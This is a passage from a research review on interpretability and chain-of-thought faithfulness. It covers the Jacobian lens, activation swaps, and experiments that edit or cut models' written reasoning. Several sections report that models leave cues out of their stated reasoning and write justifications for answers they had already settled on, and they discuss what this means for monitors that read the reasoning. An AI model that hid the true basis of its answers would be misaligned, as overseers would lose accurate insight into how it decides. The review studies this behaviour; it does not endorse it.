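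An earlier study had found a head in a different Pythia model that promotes stored facts. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, told Pythia-1.4B, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital of Poland. Over all 62,992 pairings of a country with a wrong capital, the model gave the city in the prompt 26% of the time and the real capital 43% of the time. They then multiplied the output of a single head in layer 15 by −0.7, which reverses its effect. The model now gave the city in the prompt 86% of the time and the real capital 4% of the time. (The paper's abstract puts the first figure at 88%.)

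Strengthening the same head to make the model give real capitals was less effective, raising their share only to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest this may be because the model stores many facts in its feed-forward layers rather than in the attention heads.

This head's effect depends on the subject matter, so it is not a general switch between the prompt and memory. On a dataset of facts from many domains, the same change made the model produce both the stored and the given answers less often, and other answers more often. The words that the head promotes most strongly are largely geographical. Campregher and colleagues found a similar dependence on subject matter in Pythia-6.9B, where one head supported the given fact when the answer was a place and the stored fact when it was a language.

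### Copying a premise or reasoning with it

In these three studies, the answer that follows the premise is always a word in the premise, so a model can produce it by copying. Campregher and colleagues tested different wordings, and their results suggest that GPT-2 often did this. They wrote the false statement and the sentence to be completed in three forms: one plain, one beginning with "Consider" and the subject's name, and one beginning with "Many people know" and the name. The table shows how often, in per cent, GPT-2 gave the stored fact with its heads unchanged.

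| Form of the false statement | Completing a plain sentence | Completing a "Consider" sentence | Completing a "Many people know" sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.1 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| "Consider" | 21.9 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| "Many people know" | 19.3 | 7.6 | 0.1 |

GPT-2 gave the stored fact least often when both sentences had the same form. The false statement has the same meaning in all three forms, so a model responding to its meaning should follow it about equally often in each. GPT-2's apparent acceptance of the premise seems to come partly from continuing a repeated pattern.

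Campregher and colleagues also replaced "Redefine" with other openings, such as "This is true" and "Pretend the following is true". The important heads in GPT-2 still supported the same answers, with only limited changes in strength, so these heads respond to a supposition much like an assertion.

Reasoning with a premise means using it to find something that isn't in the prompt. An example is the question "If Google had developed the iPhone, in which city would the iPhone's developer have its headquarters?" To answer "Mountain View", a model has to use the premise to identify the developer as Google and then retrieve the location of Google's headquarters.

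The copying heads in GPT-2 probably act too late to support a second retrieval. The strongest ones are in layers 9 and 10, and the last layer is layer 11, so only one or two layers remain after they copy "Google" to the end of the prompt. A model that answers such questions in one pass would need to make the premise available in an earlier layer. Yamin and colleagues' small networks show that a transformer can learn to combine a false premise with a stored fact, but the studies of individual heads don't explain how.

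### The Jacobian lens

Researchers at Anthropic have looked for unwritten intermediate steps in much larger models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words a model's activations make it more likely to write, immediately or later. The researchers used it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated the main experiments on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

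The logit lens works poorly in lower layers because models encode information differently there than in the last layer. The Jacobian lens adds a translation between the two. Suppose an experimenter slightly raises one number in the activations at a middle layer and measures how the numbers in the final layer change. If a rise of 0.01 in the first number produces a rise of 0.02 in another, the rate of change is 2. A Jacobian is a table of all such rates, and Gurnee and colleagues average it over many positions and 1,000 passages of text:

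J = E[ ∂z(t′) / ∂h(t) ]

Here h(t) is the vector of activations at position t in the chosen layer, and z(t′) is the vector at position t′ in the final layer. E is the average over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and all the passages. Each layer has its own J.

Averaging is important because the rates in a single passage also reflect how that passage uses a concept. For example, "spider" might make the model more likely to write "eight" in a question about legs. Over many passages, such effects should mostly cancel out, leaving the general tendency of an activation to make the model write a certain word.

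To read a vector h, the researchers translate it with J and then apply the model's own last step:

probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

W is the matrix the model uses to score each token, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Leaving out J gives the logit lens.

In one demonstration, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in higher ones. The model wrote neither word, so it was reasoning internally while writing unrelated text.

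The lens also assigns each token a direction in the activations, called a J-lens vector. There are more of these vectors than there are numbers in an activation vector, so a mixture of enough of them may be able to reproduce any activations. To get a more useful set of activations, Gurnee and colleagues include only those that can be made by mixing a few J-lens vectors, usually 25 at most, with no negative amounts. They call this set the J-space. It accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

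Its contents are meaningful only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model's layers. Below this range, the lens mostly returns noise, and above it, the lens mostly shows the word the model is about to write.

### Swapping a concept the model never writes

A word that the lens finds might play no part in the answer, just as a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested the concepts they found by changing them. Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed to 6.

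The swap works by measuring how much of each of the two J-lens vectors the activations contain and exchanging the amounts:

new h = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V contains the two vectors, c contains the amount of each, and σ swaps the two amounts. If the activations contained 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap would subtract 2.5 units of the "spider" vector, add 2.5 units of the "ant" vector, and leave the rest of the activations unchanged. The researchers make this change at every position in the prompt.

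They then ran swaps on 50 two-hop questions, each time replacing the real intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. They counted a swap as successful if the answer that fits the new concept became the model's most likely next word. Swaps succeeded in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The swap could also have changed the answer directly, without the model using the animal to look up the number of legs, if the "spider" vector contained a bit of "8" and the "ant" vector a bit of "6". Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer itself at different depths. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the animal to find the number.

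They also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activations. For each intermediate concept in 90 two-hop questions, they built a probe without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied the concept in different ways. They split the probe into the part inside the J-space, which made up only 10–15% of its variation, and the part outside it. The table shows how often the model's answer followed the swap.

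| What the researchers swapped | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The part of the probe inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside it | 28% |
| The part outside it, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

In the last row, swapping the remaining 85–90% of the probe had almost no effect when the concept couldn't re-enter the J-space at later layers. The model seems to depend on a small part of its activations to pass an intermediate fact from one step to the next.

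Gurnee and colleagues describe an earlier, similar finding by a group outside Anthropic, led by Li. The group used a simpler tool, the logit lens, to read the intermediate entity in multi-hop questions from middle layers. The group could also redirect the answer by patching along the directions the lens found. When Gurnee and colleagues compared the two lenses on their own models, swaps along J-lens vectors changed the answer substantially more often than swaps along logit-lens vectors.

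Balesni and colleagues suspected that their models failed to combine new facts because writing a name and looking up a fact about it use different activations. J-lens vectors are defined by what they lead the model to write, but swapping them also changes what the model looks up next. For familiar concepts such as spiders, the same activations therefore seem to be used for both. This fits the idea that models fail with new names because training hasn't yet connected the activations for writing a name to those for looking up facts about it, though neither study tested this.

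A longer calculation also left intermediate results in the J-space. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answered 49, and the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively higher layers. Activation patching confirmed that those layers mattered for the calculation. The prediction step in the question about y = 2x + u is no harder, so Opus 4.5 could presumably do it without writing if it knew u.

### Do any of these prompts contain a hypothetical premise?

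None of the prompts that Gurnee and colleagues quote in their account of internal reasoning has a hypothetical premise. They ask about real animals, real countries and plain sums. They also ask for a rhyme, for the opposite of a Chinese word, and for a choice between two options after a good or bad result. (Their term "counterfactual reflection training" refers to a training method, not to questions of this kind.)

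The swap resembles a hypothetical premise that an experimenter imposes inside the model. After the "ant" swap, the model answers as it should if the web-spinning animal were an ant, so the later steps can work with a substituted fact. But the experimenter has already done the hard part, replacing the stored fact and keeping it from coming back, which a model has to do itself when it reads a false premise in a sentence.

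A suitable test question would be "If the Eiffel Tower were in Kyoto, what would be the capital of the country it stood in?" To reach the correct answer, Tokyo, the model has to identify the country as Japan, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. An experimenter could check whether the lens shows "Japan", and whether swapping it for "Egypt" changes the answer to Cairo.

The test would be even more useful on questions that the model gets wrong. If the model answers "Paris" and "Japan" never appears, it probably didn't use the premise. If "Japan" and "France" both appear, the premise may have reached the middle layers, where the stored fact overrode it. Telling these cases apart would help explain why some answers in Yamin and colleagues' study switched between the premise and stored knowledge.

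### Suppressing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole to see which abilities depend on it. At each position, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors across a band of layers. They kept the vector for any token among the model's ten most likely next words, to avoid simply blocking the answer. With the widest band of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

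Sonnet 4.5 still did about as well as usual on many other tasks, including answering multiple-choice exam questions, judging the sentiment of a text and finding answers in a passage. It did much worse at summarising, translating and completing analogies.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, suppressing the J-space harmed Sonnet 4.5's performance much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the model no longer having to hold an intermediate result internally once it has written it down. If so, written and silent reasoning can partly replace each other.

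However, the design of the experiment may exaggerate the difference. The procedure does not remove the model's likely next words, so it leaves 21 in place when the model is about to write "21" as a step, but it can remove 21 when the model uses it silently on the way to 49. The suppression may therefore remove fewer of the relevant numbers when the model writes. Removing a random set of equally important vectors in both conditions would be a fairer comparison.

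Some computations don't depend on the J-space even when the relevant concept appears in it. Researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

Gurnee and colleagues call tasks of this second sort automatic, including recalling a single fact. Completing "iPhone was developed by" with a word from the previous sentence could be automatic too. If so, the lens might show little about the "Redefine" prompts but more about the Kyoto question, where the model has to use a fact from the premise in a further step.

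### What the lens can miss

The Jacobian lens can identify only concepts expressed by a single token. For example, it shows "blackmail" as "black" because the tokeniser splits the word. Gurnee and colleagues built an alternative using activations from passages where a given word is about to appear. This let them swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and change the composer's nationality from Russian to German, which they couldn't do with the ordinary lens. They regard this version as a proof of concept.

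For hypothetical questions, a more serious limit is that the lens lists concepts without showing how they relate. Suppose it lists "Paris", "France" and "Italy" while a model answers the question that supposes Paris is in Italy. The list doesn't show which country the model treats as Paris's real location and which as the supposed one. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that models may organise these concepts in ways that the lens can't detect.

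They also couldn't interpret some of the readings, and they can't predict which tasks will use the J-space. In the lowest third of the layers, they don't know whether the J-space is empty or the lens fails to read it. A concept's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use it.

Even in the best cases, swaps failed on 30% of the two-hop questions. In another experiment, the researchers applied the same kind of swap to questions about countries, months, animals and number words. For example, they replaced France with China when the model was asked about France's capital, language and continent. The model gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Failures were more common when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, so the model may have been using a form of the concept that the J-lens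 vector doesn't capture.

Outside researchers can't repeat the swaps on Claude because Anthropic doesn't release its weights. But Gurnee and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers can use the method on open models.

### Steering a model into reasoning

Researchers can also try to trigger reasoning by changing a model's activations instead of its prompt. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a small number of active components called features, and look for features linked to step-by-step reasoning. In some models, strengthening one or a few of these features raises accuracy about as much as a chain-of-thought prompt does. Suppressing them lowers accuracy even when researchers prompt the model to reason step by step.

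This result would be evidence against the need for written steps only if the steered models answered without writing any. The steering is meant to induce reasoning behaviour, and an ordinary language model reasons at length by writing. Strengthening the feature may therefore have the same effect as the prompt "Let's think step by step", which causes the model to write steps that it then uses. An experimenter could test this by strengthening the feature and requiring the answer as the first token. If accuracy still rose, the feature would be improving the computation that the model does before it writes anything.

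The effect also doesn't appear everywhere. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a small test on Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, an open Google model. The researchers strengthened the three features that seemed most related to reasoning, one at a time. Accuracy on AIME, a set of competition maths problems, stayed at 26.7% with one feature and fell to 20.0% and 10.0% with the other two. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, it fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%.

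Testing three features at one layer of one model can't rule out that other features work. The same paper also argues that higher accuracy after steering wouldn't prove that a feature encodes reasoning, because adding simple words to a model's text can raise scores on these benchmarks too.

### A value the model has to infer

None of these experiments involves finding a hidden value that a large model has inferred from an observation and replacing it with another. Models recall the intermediate concepts in the two-hop questions as stored facts and calculate the intermediate numbers in the sums by working forwards, so neither task requires abduction.

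The program with the hidden number r, where r is 6 and the right answer is 120, would make a good test. An experimenter could look for "six" in the middle layers of a model that answers correctly without writing, and then swap it for "three". If the model uses r, its answer should change to 23. Neither 6 nor 3 appears in the question, so the swap wouldn't alter the program itself. The experimenter would have to maintain the swap across many layers, because the model could infer 6 again from the observed output of −4, which is still in the prompt.

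The same experiment wouldn't work as well for y = 2x + u, because if "one" didn't appear in the lens, the model might have taken the shortcut that skips u.

Numbers may also be hard to swap with the current method. Among the four categories Gurnee and colleagues tested, number words had the weakest presence in the lens and swapped poorly. The researchers suggest that the model may handle small whole numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a form that doesn't match the vectors for the corresponding words. If the answer stayed at 120 after a swap, it would be hard to tell whether the model had never inferred r or the swap had missed where r was stored.

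## When a model does write steps, does its answer depend on them?

A model's answer often depends on its written steps, but it depends on them less when the model was confident of an answer before it started writing. Models rely heavily on these steps for algebra and arithmetic word problems, and much less for exam questions that mainly test recall.

This evidence is indirect because the tasks are sums, logic puzzles, exam questions and moral judgements, not counterfactual questions. Most of the experiments also measure how sensitive an answer is to the written steps, which doesn't show that the model needed them.

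### The first tests

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of reasoning short or inserted a mistake into them, and counted how often the model's answer changed. The table shows averages over all the places where they cut or edited. Scores range from 0 (the answer never changed) to 1 (it always changed). Accuracy is in per cent.

| Task | Change after a cut | Change after a mistake | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps |
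|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| Logic from civil service exams (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| Harder school science (ARC Challenge) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
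| Easier school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The model depended most on its steps in algebra, where it did little better than guessing when it answered without them. In the three science tasks, writing out all the steps changed its answer less than 10% of the time.

In every task, adding a mistake to the written steps changed more answers than cutting steps did. The model evidently sometimes followed a wrong step even when it could have reached its usual answer without that step. In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer is that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the experimenters changed the 24 to 20 in the model's steps, the model worked out 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

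Lanham and colleagues also reworded the chains and found that accuracy stayed about the same, so the model wasn't hiding useful information in its choice of words. Larger models depended less on their steps in most tasks, and models depended less on them in easier additions. (*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports the finding about size the wrong way round.)

Also in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues changed the prompt instead of the reasoning by adding cues, such as a hint from the user about the answer. According to Jeripity Venkata's *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), the cues shifted the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their reasoning. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) adds that accuracy fell significantly and that models often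 wrote reasoning to justify wrong answers.

A model's answer may still depend on its written steps when those steps omit the cue. The cue may lead the model to write a biased argument, and the model may then take its answer from that argument. Neither study looked inside the models, so neither could tell whether this happened. Later researchers have examined the activations as well, and have measured the effect of single steps.

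### Which steps matter?

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupted one reasoning step at a time and deleted everything after it. In arithmetic word problems, they changed a line such as "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32". In logic puzzles about invented creatures, they changed "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus". In a task about closing brackets in the right order, they changed the running count of open brackets.

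They then measured how much the corruption reduced the model's confidence in the right answer. The margin m is the right answer's logit (its score before the model turns scores into probabilities) minus the highest logit of any other token. Normalised logit difference decay (NLDD) is the percentage of the margin that the corruption removes:

NLDD = 100 × (m_clean − m_corrupted) / |m_clean|

If the margin falls from 10 to 4, the NLDD is 60. Above 100, the model prefers a wrong answer, and below 0, the corruption has made it more confident of the right one. (Ye and colleagues first divide both margins by a constant to make models comparable, but the constant cancels out in this formula.)

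The study tested three open models on 100 problems per task. The table gives the average NLDD, followed by the step where corruption had the largest effect.

| Task | Steps | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 8 | 96.7 (step 6) | 96.1 (step 5) | 61.5 (step 6) |
| Logic puzzles | 16 | 20.6 (step 16) | 84.3 (step 16) | −52.5 (step 11) |
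| Brackets | 12 | 0.6 (step 11) | 8.0 (step 11) | 12.4 (step 9) |

In the word problems, corrupting a step removed almost all of the margin for Llama and DeepSeek, so their answers clearly depended on the written steps. Corrupting a step had little effect in the bracket task, but the models also did poorly on that task. Gemma got none of the bracket questions right, so its score there is hard to interpret.

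All three models got at least 99% of the logic puzzles right, but their dependence on the written steps varied widely. Ye and colleagues take Gemma's negative score to mean that the steps distracted it from an answer it had already computed. The corruption may also have favoured the right answer by accident. In the puzzle they print, the right answer is "False", and a step beginning with "No" could make a model more likely to write "False". The same kind of edit lowered the other two models' confidence, so this can't be a general effect. Separate scores for puzzles with the answer "True" would help show whether it happened with Gemma.

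Ye and colleagues call the step with the largest effect the "reasoning horizon". They place it 70–85% of the way through a chain and conclude that later steps contribute little or even do harm. But the horizons in their table range from 63% (step 5 of 8) to 100%. In the logic puzzles, the last step had the largest effect for Llama and DeepSeek, so there were no later steps to discount. Their definition also produces a horizon whether or not the effect drops sharply afterwards, because any set of scores has a maximum.

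When late steps matter less, it may be because the model already has what it needs from earlier ones. Suppose it has written that Janet sells 9 eggs at 2 dollars each and makes 18 dollars. Corrupting a closing sentence that repeats the 18 might not change the answer, even though the model got the answer from its written steps. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish this case from one where the model ignores the late step.

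*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) describes a test in which the model can recover from each corrupted step by writing a new continuation. Researchers ran this repeatedly on ten questions and scored each step higher the more often corrupting it made a successful chain fail. The average score rose from 0.41 in the original chains to 0.88 after they removed dispensable steps. Ten questions is a very small sample, but these chains evidently contained a lot of text that the models didn't need.

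### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model is already confident in its answer but keeps writing as if still working it out.

To measure this, they calculated how quickly their probe and the second model, which read only the text, each became more accurate as the reasoning went on. The table gives the average gap between those two rates. A value near 0 means that information about the answer built up at about the same rate in the activations and in the text.

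| Model | General exam questions | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

DeepSeek-R1 fits the description of performative reasoning on easy questions and genuine reasoning on hard ones. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS fits it less well, because its gap of 0.227 on the science questions is still over half its gap on the exam questions.

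Part of the gap could be an ordinary delay between working out an answer and writing it down, because the second model couldn't identify an answer until the text indicated one. But on the exam questions, the probe was already quite accurate at the beginning of the reasoning, when the model had written almost nothing.

Boppana and colleagues also stopped the reasoning once the probe was confident. This cut tokens by up to 80% on the exam questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. So the models didn't need most of their written reasoning on the exam questions, but they seemed to need a large part of it on the science questions.

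At least some of the visible hesitation was genuine. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probe's reading also shifted a lot, though it was less clear whether the two happened at the same moment.

In *CopT*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between easy and hard problems. They had the model draft an answer first and reason at length only if the draft looked unreliable. With Qwen3-8B, this cut the text on grade-school maths by 55% without lowering accuracy, but cut it by less than 5% on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition. The drafts can contain working of their own, so the saving on easy problems shows only that the model could skip long reasoning, not that it could answer without any steps.

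### When an edit changes how the model works

An edit can make a model stop relying on text that it would normally use. Researchers at Brown University demonstrated this with three-digit additions. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, used GPT-OSS-20B, which might be able to do such sums with or without written steps. One chain ran:

111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

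They changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model wrote 641 next, as it should if it relied on that number. The model followed the edit 39.3% of the time on average across all the steps they tested this way, but only 21.1% of the time at this step.

The edit contradicted the previous sum, which still ended in 511. When Kang and colleagues changed both copies to 611, the model wrote 641 every time. If it had been relying on a hidden calculation of 541, it should have kept writing 541 at least sometimes. This is evidence against concluding from the first edit, as the usual reasoning would, that the model mostly didn't depend on the 511.

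The final answer followed the same pattern. The total appears twice in the text before the model gives its answer. When the researchers changed only the second copy, the model always gave the original total, but when they changed both, it gave the altered total 99.2% of the time.

To see how the model avoided a contradictory number, they recorded its attention patterns (how much each position draws on every other) in unedited additions. They then imposed these patterns on the runs where only the second 511 had changed. The model followed the edit 73.3% of the time, up from 21.1%. With attention patterns from other edited runs, it did so only 14.7% of the time, so freezing attention alone doesn't explain the increase. The model seems to have detected the inconsistency and shifted its attention elsewhere.

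Freezing attention is itself an interference because it prevents the model from comparing the edited number with other parts of the text. It may therefore exaggerate the answer's dependence on the written steps as well as reveal it. Kang and colleagues conclude more broadly that experiments may often be unable to show which mechanism a model uses when nobody interferes.

That seems too pessimistic for some of the findings above. Their result mainly weakens studies that take an ignored edit as evidence that the text didn't matter. For example, Llama's low scores on the logic puzzles could partly be due to the model detecting the false step, since the original rules were still in the prompt. The large effects on arithmetic word problems are less open to this objection because the answers changed when the text was edited.

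Lanham and colleagues' ranking of tasks also holds up fairly well, because they got almost the same ranking by cutting the text, which gives the model no false statement to detect. Boppana and colleagues' probes read the activations without altering them, so this kind of side effect can't explain the probes' early answers.

Kang and colleagues also let the model continue freely after an edit. They labelled 60 continuations by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 73.3% of them and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In another 10%, it added an odd extra step that brought the sum back to the right total, such as rewriting 252 + 175 as 252 + 500 − 325. In the remaining 13.3%, it carried the error through the steps but still wrote the right total.

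In a test that records only the final answer, all but the 3.3% would count as cases where the answer did not depend on the model's reasoning. The open corrections may be genuine reasoning, but the last two groups look much more like justifications for a total the model already had.

### Influences that the model doesn't mention

Newer models still leave out things that affect their answers. According to Jeripity Venkata, *Lie to Me* (2026) tested twelve reasoning models, which acknowledged planted cues 87.5% of the time in their thinking but only 28.6% of the time in the answers they showed users. Some researchers try to train models to mention such cues more often, as in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026).

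In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find where an unmentioned cue acts. They gave two open models descriptions of real disputes and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. In half of the prompts, they added "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

The sentence lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% in Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% in a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters. Among 500 sampled responses from each model, a keyword search and manual check found mentions of the suggestion in 4 of Gemma's responses and 113 of DeepSeek's, though the search could have missed some.

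Two responses from the same model can differ by chance, which makes it hard to see what the suggestion changed. Im and colleagues therefore ran the same response through the model twice, with and without the suggestion in the prompt. At every word, they compared the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. The response was identical both times, so any difference had to come from the prompt through the activations. They call this a behavioural counterfactual because it concerns what the model would have done under another prompt, although the question put to the model isn't counterfactual.

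They then trained a small network to edit the activations in a middle layer so that the probabilities under one prompt resembled those under the other. The most important edits were often at the words of the final question and at tokens with almost no meaning, such as indentation, line breaks and punctuation.

To check this in the original model, they copied real activations at those positions from one run to the other and calculated how much of the difference disappeared:

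recovery = 1 − (difference after the change / difference before it)

If the difference fell from 0.10 to 0.08, recovery would be 20%. Replacing activations at the question and the meaningless tokens recovered 16.2% in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Replacing them at the same number of random positions recovered much less.

Im and colleagues describe this as a substantial part of the suggestion's influence, though more than 80% remains unexplained. Some of the rest may come from later positions attending directly to the suggestion, which was still in the prompt. The recovery figures are averages over whole responses, so they don't show how many final answers changed through this route.

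Even so, the method detects effects that a reader of the response would miss. In a dispute about a delayed flight, an edit that simulated removing the suggestion made Gemma more likely to blame the attendants' "behavior" than their "service". The suggestion had changed how the model framed the case, but a reader would have no reason to connect that wording to a remark in the prompt.

### What a model writes when its answer changes

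Jeripity Venkata studied a different influence, a document that contradicts what the model has learned. The test used 200 factual questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones. It covered eight models, counting versions with and without a reasoning mode as separate models.

For the obscure subjects, one prompt showed the model its earlier answer and then presented a false claim as something the user had found in a source. Another prompt gave the same claim but told the model to rely on its own knowledge. In 71 cases, a model accepted the claim under one prompt and rejected it under the other.

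The reasoning behind these opposite answers was nearly the same. On a measure of textual similarity, pairs of reasoning texts averaged 0.784 when the answers were opposite and 0.817 when they were the same, compared with 0.140 for reasoning about unrelated questions. Given the false claim that Tsutomu Seki is a politician, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both times that he was an astronomer who discovered a comet and taught the guitar, but it went along with the claim once and rejected it once. Only GPT-4o's reasoning reliably changed with its answer.

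Jeripity Venkata concludes that the argument is the wrong thing for a monitor to read. But before comparing the texts, the study removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which are where a model would explain why it had accepted or rejected the claim. The high similarity therefore shows that most of the reasoning is a list of facts that stays the same whichever answer the model gives, but it doesn't show that the models concealed their reason.

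A separate count suggests that models that followed a false claim usually didn't invent independent knowledge of it. Among 2,763 such responses, between 3.6% and 15.2%, depending on the model, seemed to say that the model knew the claim independently. A manual check found that about 40% of these cases were false alarms.

The study edited none of the reasoning, so it can't show whether the answers depended on that reasoning. The few words that differed might have determined the answer, or the model might have reached its answer first and added those words to fit.

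### Does difficulty explain the pattern?

Much of the evidence fits the idea that models depend on written steps when a question is hard for them. Lanham and colleagues found the strongest dependence on algebra questions and the weakest on easy science questions. Boppana and colleagues gave the same exam questions to models of different sizes in the DeepSeek-R1 family. A probe could read the final answer early in the largest model's reasoning. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half. Since the questions were identical, the difference depends on how hard they are for each model.

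But difficulty can't explain everything. Ye and colleagues' three models solved almost all the logic puzzles but differed greatly in how much a corrupted step affected them. GPT-OSS-20B followed wrong numbers even in easy additions whenever the text was consistent.

A model can also find a question hard without relying on its written steps, if it is confident of a wrong answer. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this confidence in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the probability each model gave every option when it had to answer directly. A model has a strong prior belief if it gives one option 95%, and almost none if it spreads its probability evenly.

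The main case was Mistral-7B answering common-sense questions. When the model's prior belief was strong, its answer tended to stay right or wrong after it wrote out its reasoning, and the reasoning was shorter and mostly argued for its first answer. The reasoning changed its answer more often when its prior belief was weak. These are correlations, so a third factor could be involved, such as how often similar questions appeared in training.

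Prior confidence explains the results better than difficulty alone. Models usually can't produce the answer to an algebra problem immediately, so they start with no strong belief about it. The three models Wan and colleagues tested gained 13 to 28 points from written reasoning on algebra, while Mistral lost 2 points on the common-sense questions. Prior confidence doesn't explain the addition results, where GPT-OSS-20B probably could have found the total itself but copied it from the text.

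### Edited reasoning on counterfactual questions

A search found no experiments that edit a model's reasoning on what-if questions. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) uses altered reasoning chains and "counterfactual questions", but these are ordinary questions that GPT-4 rewrote to change the answer. They don't ask what would follow from a different condition.

*Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents* (NeurIPS 2025) proposes a design that would suit such an experiment. The design is meant to test whether writing steps makes a model that uses tools such as search more likely to give a final answer that agrees with the evidence it retrieved. The model answers with no steps, with its own steps or with altered ones, while the evidence stays fixed. The abstract reports no results. For a counterfactual question, the fixed evidence would be the observation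 from which the model has to infer the hidden value.

The policy questions that He used would be easy to adapt. The chain-of-thought prompt has the model list the main causal channels, then any confounding factors, and then the direction in which the outcome would have moved without the policy. For the daycare centres that fined late parents, a model might write that the fine made lateness feel acceptable. An experimenter could change this to say that the fine deterred parents, delete the rest, and see whether the model switches from predicting less lateness without the fine to predicting more. But a model that has memorised the published finding might correct the edit, so an invented policy would give a clearer result.

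The program with the hidden number r avoids that problem, because no model has a stored belief about r. If prior confidence weakens dependence on the text, models should rely more on their written value of r than on what they write about Paris and the Eiffel Tower. To test this, the experimenter would need an observation that fits both the original and the edited value of r. The experimenter would also have to change every written copy of r, because GPT-OSS-20B mostly ignored an edited number when another copy contradicted it.

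## Can training change whether the written steps are needed?

A model may need written steps because of how its developers trained it, even when the question doesn't require them. Yamin and colleagues' small networks learned to answer two-step questions with false premises without written steps, but only when the original training included such premises. Training can also encourage a model to write out its reasoning, by rewarding right answers that follow written steps. This raises accuracy on full counterfactual questions, though the studies below don't show that the trained models use the text to reach their answers. Small networks have also learned to do short calculations without writing, but on long ones they usually fall far behind networks that write out each step.

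The first three studies below are direct evidence, because they trained or tested models on what-if questions. The others are indirect.

### Training a model to write better reasoning

Vashishtha and colleagues tried two ways of training three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on their programs with a hidden number. They trained the models only on short programs with if-else branches.

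The first method is imitation, in which a model learns to reproduce reasoning written by a stronger model, here DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes 24 attempts at each question and software checks the final list of outputs. Training then makes the attempts with exactly the right list more likely, whatever reasoning they contain. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter model listed exactly the right outputs, in per cent.

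| Programs | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short if-else, as in training | 13.9 | 59.0 | 67.8 |
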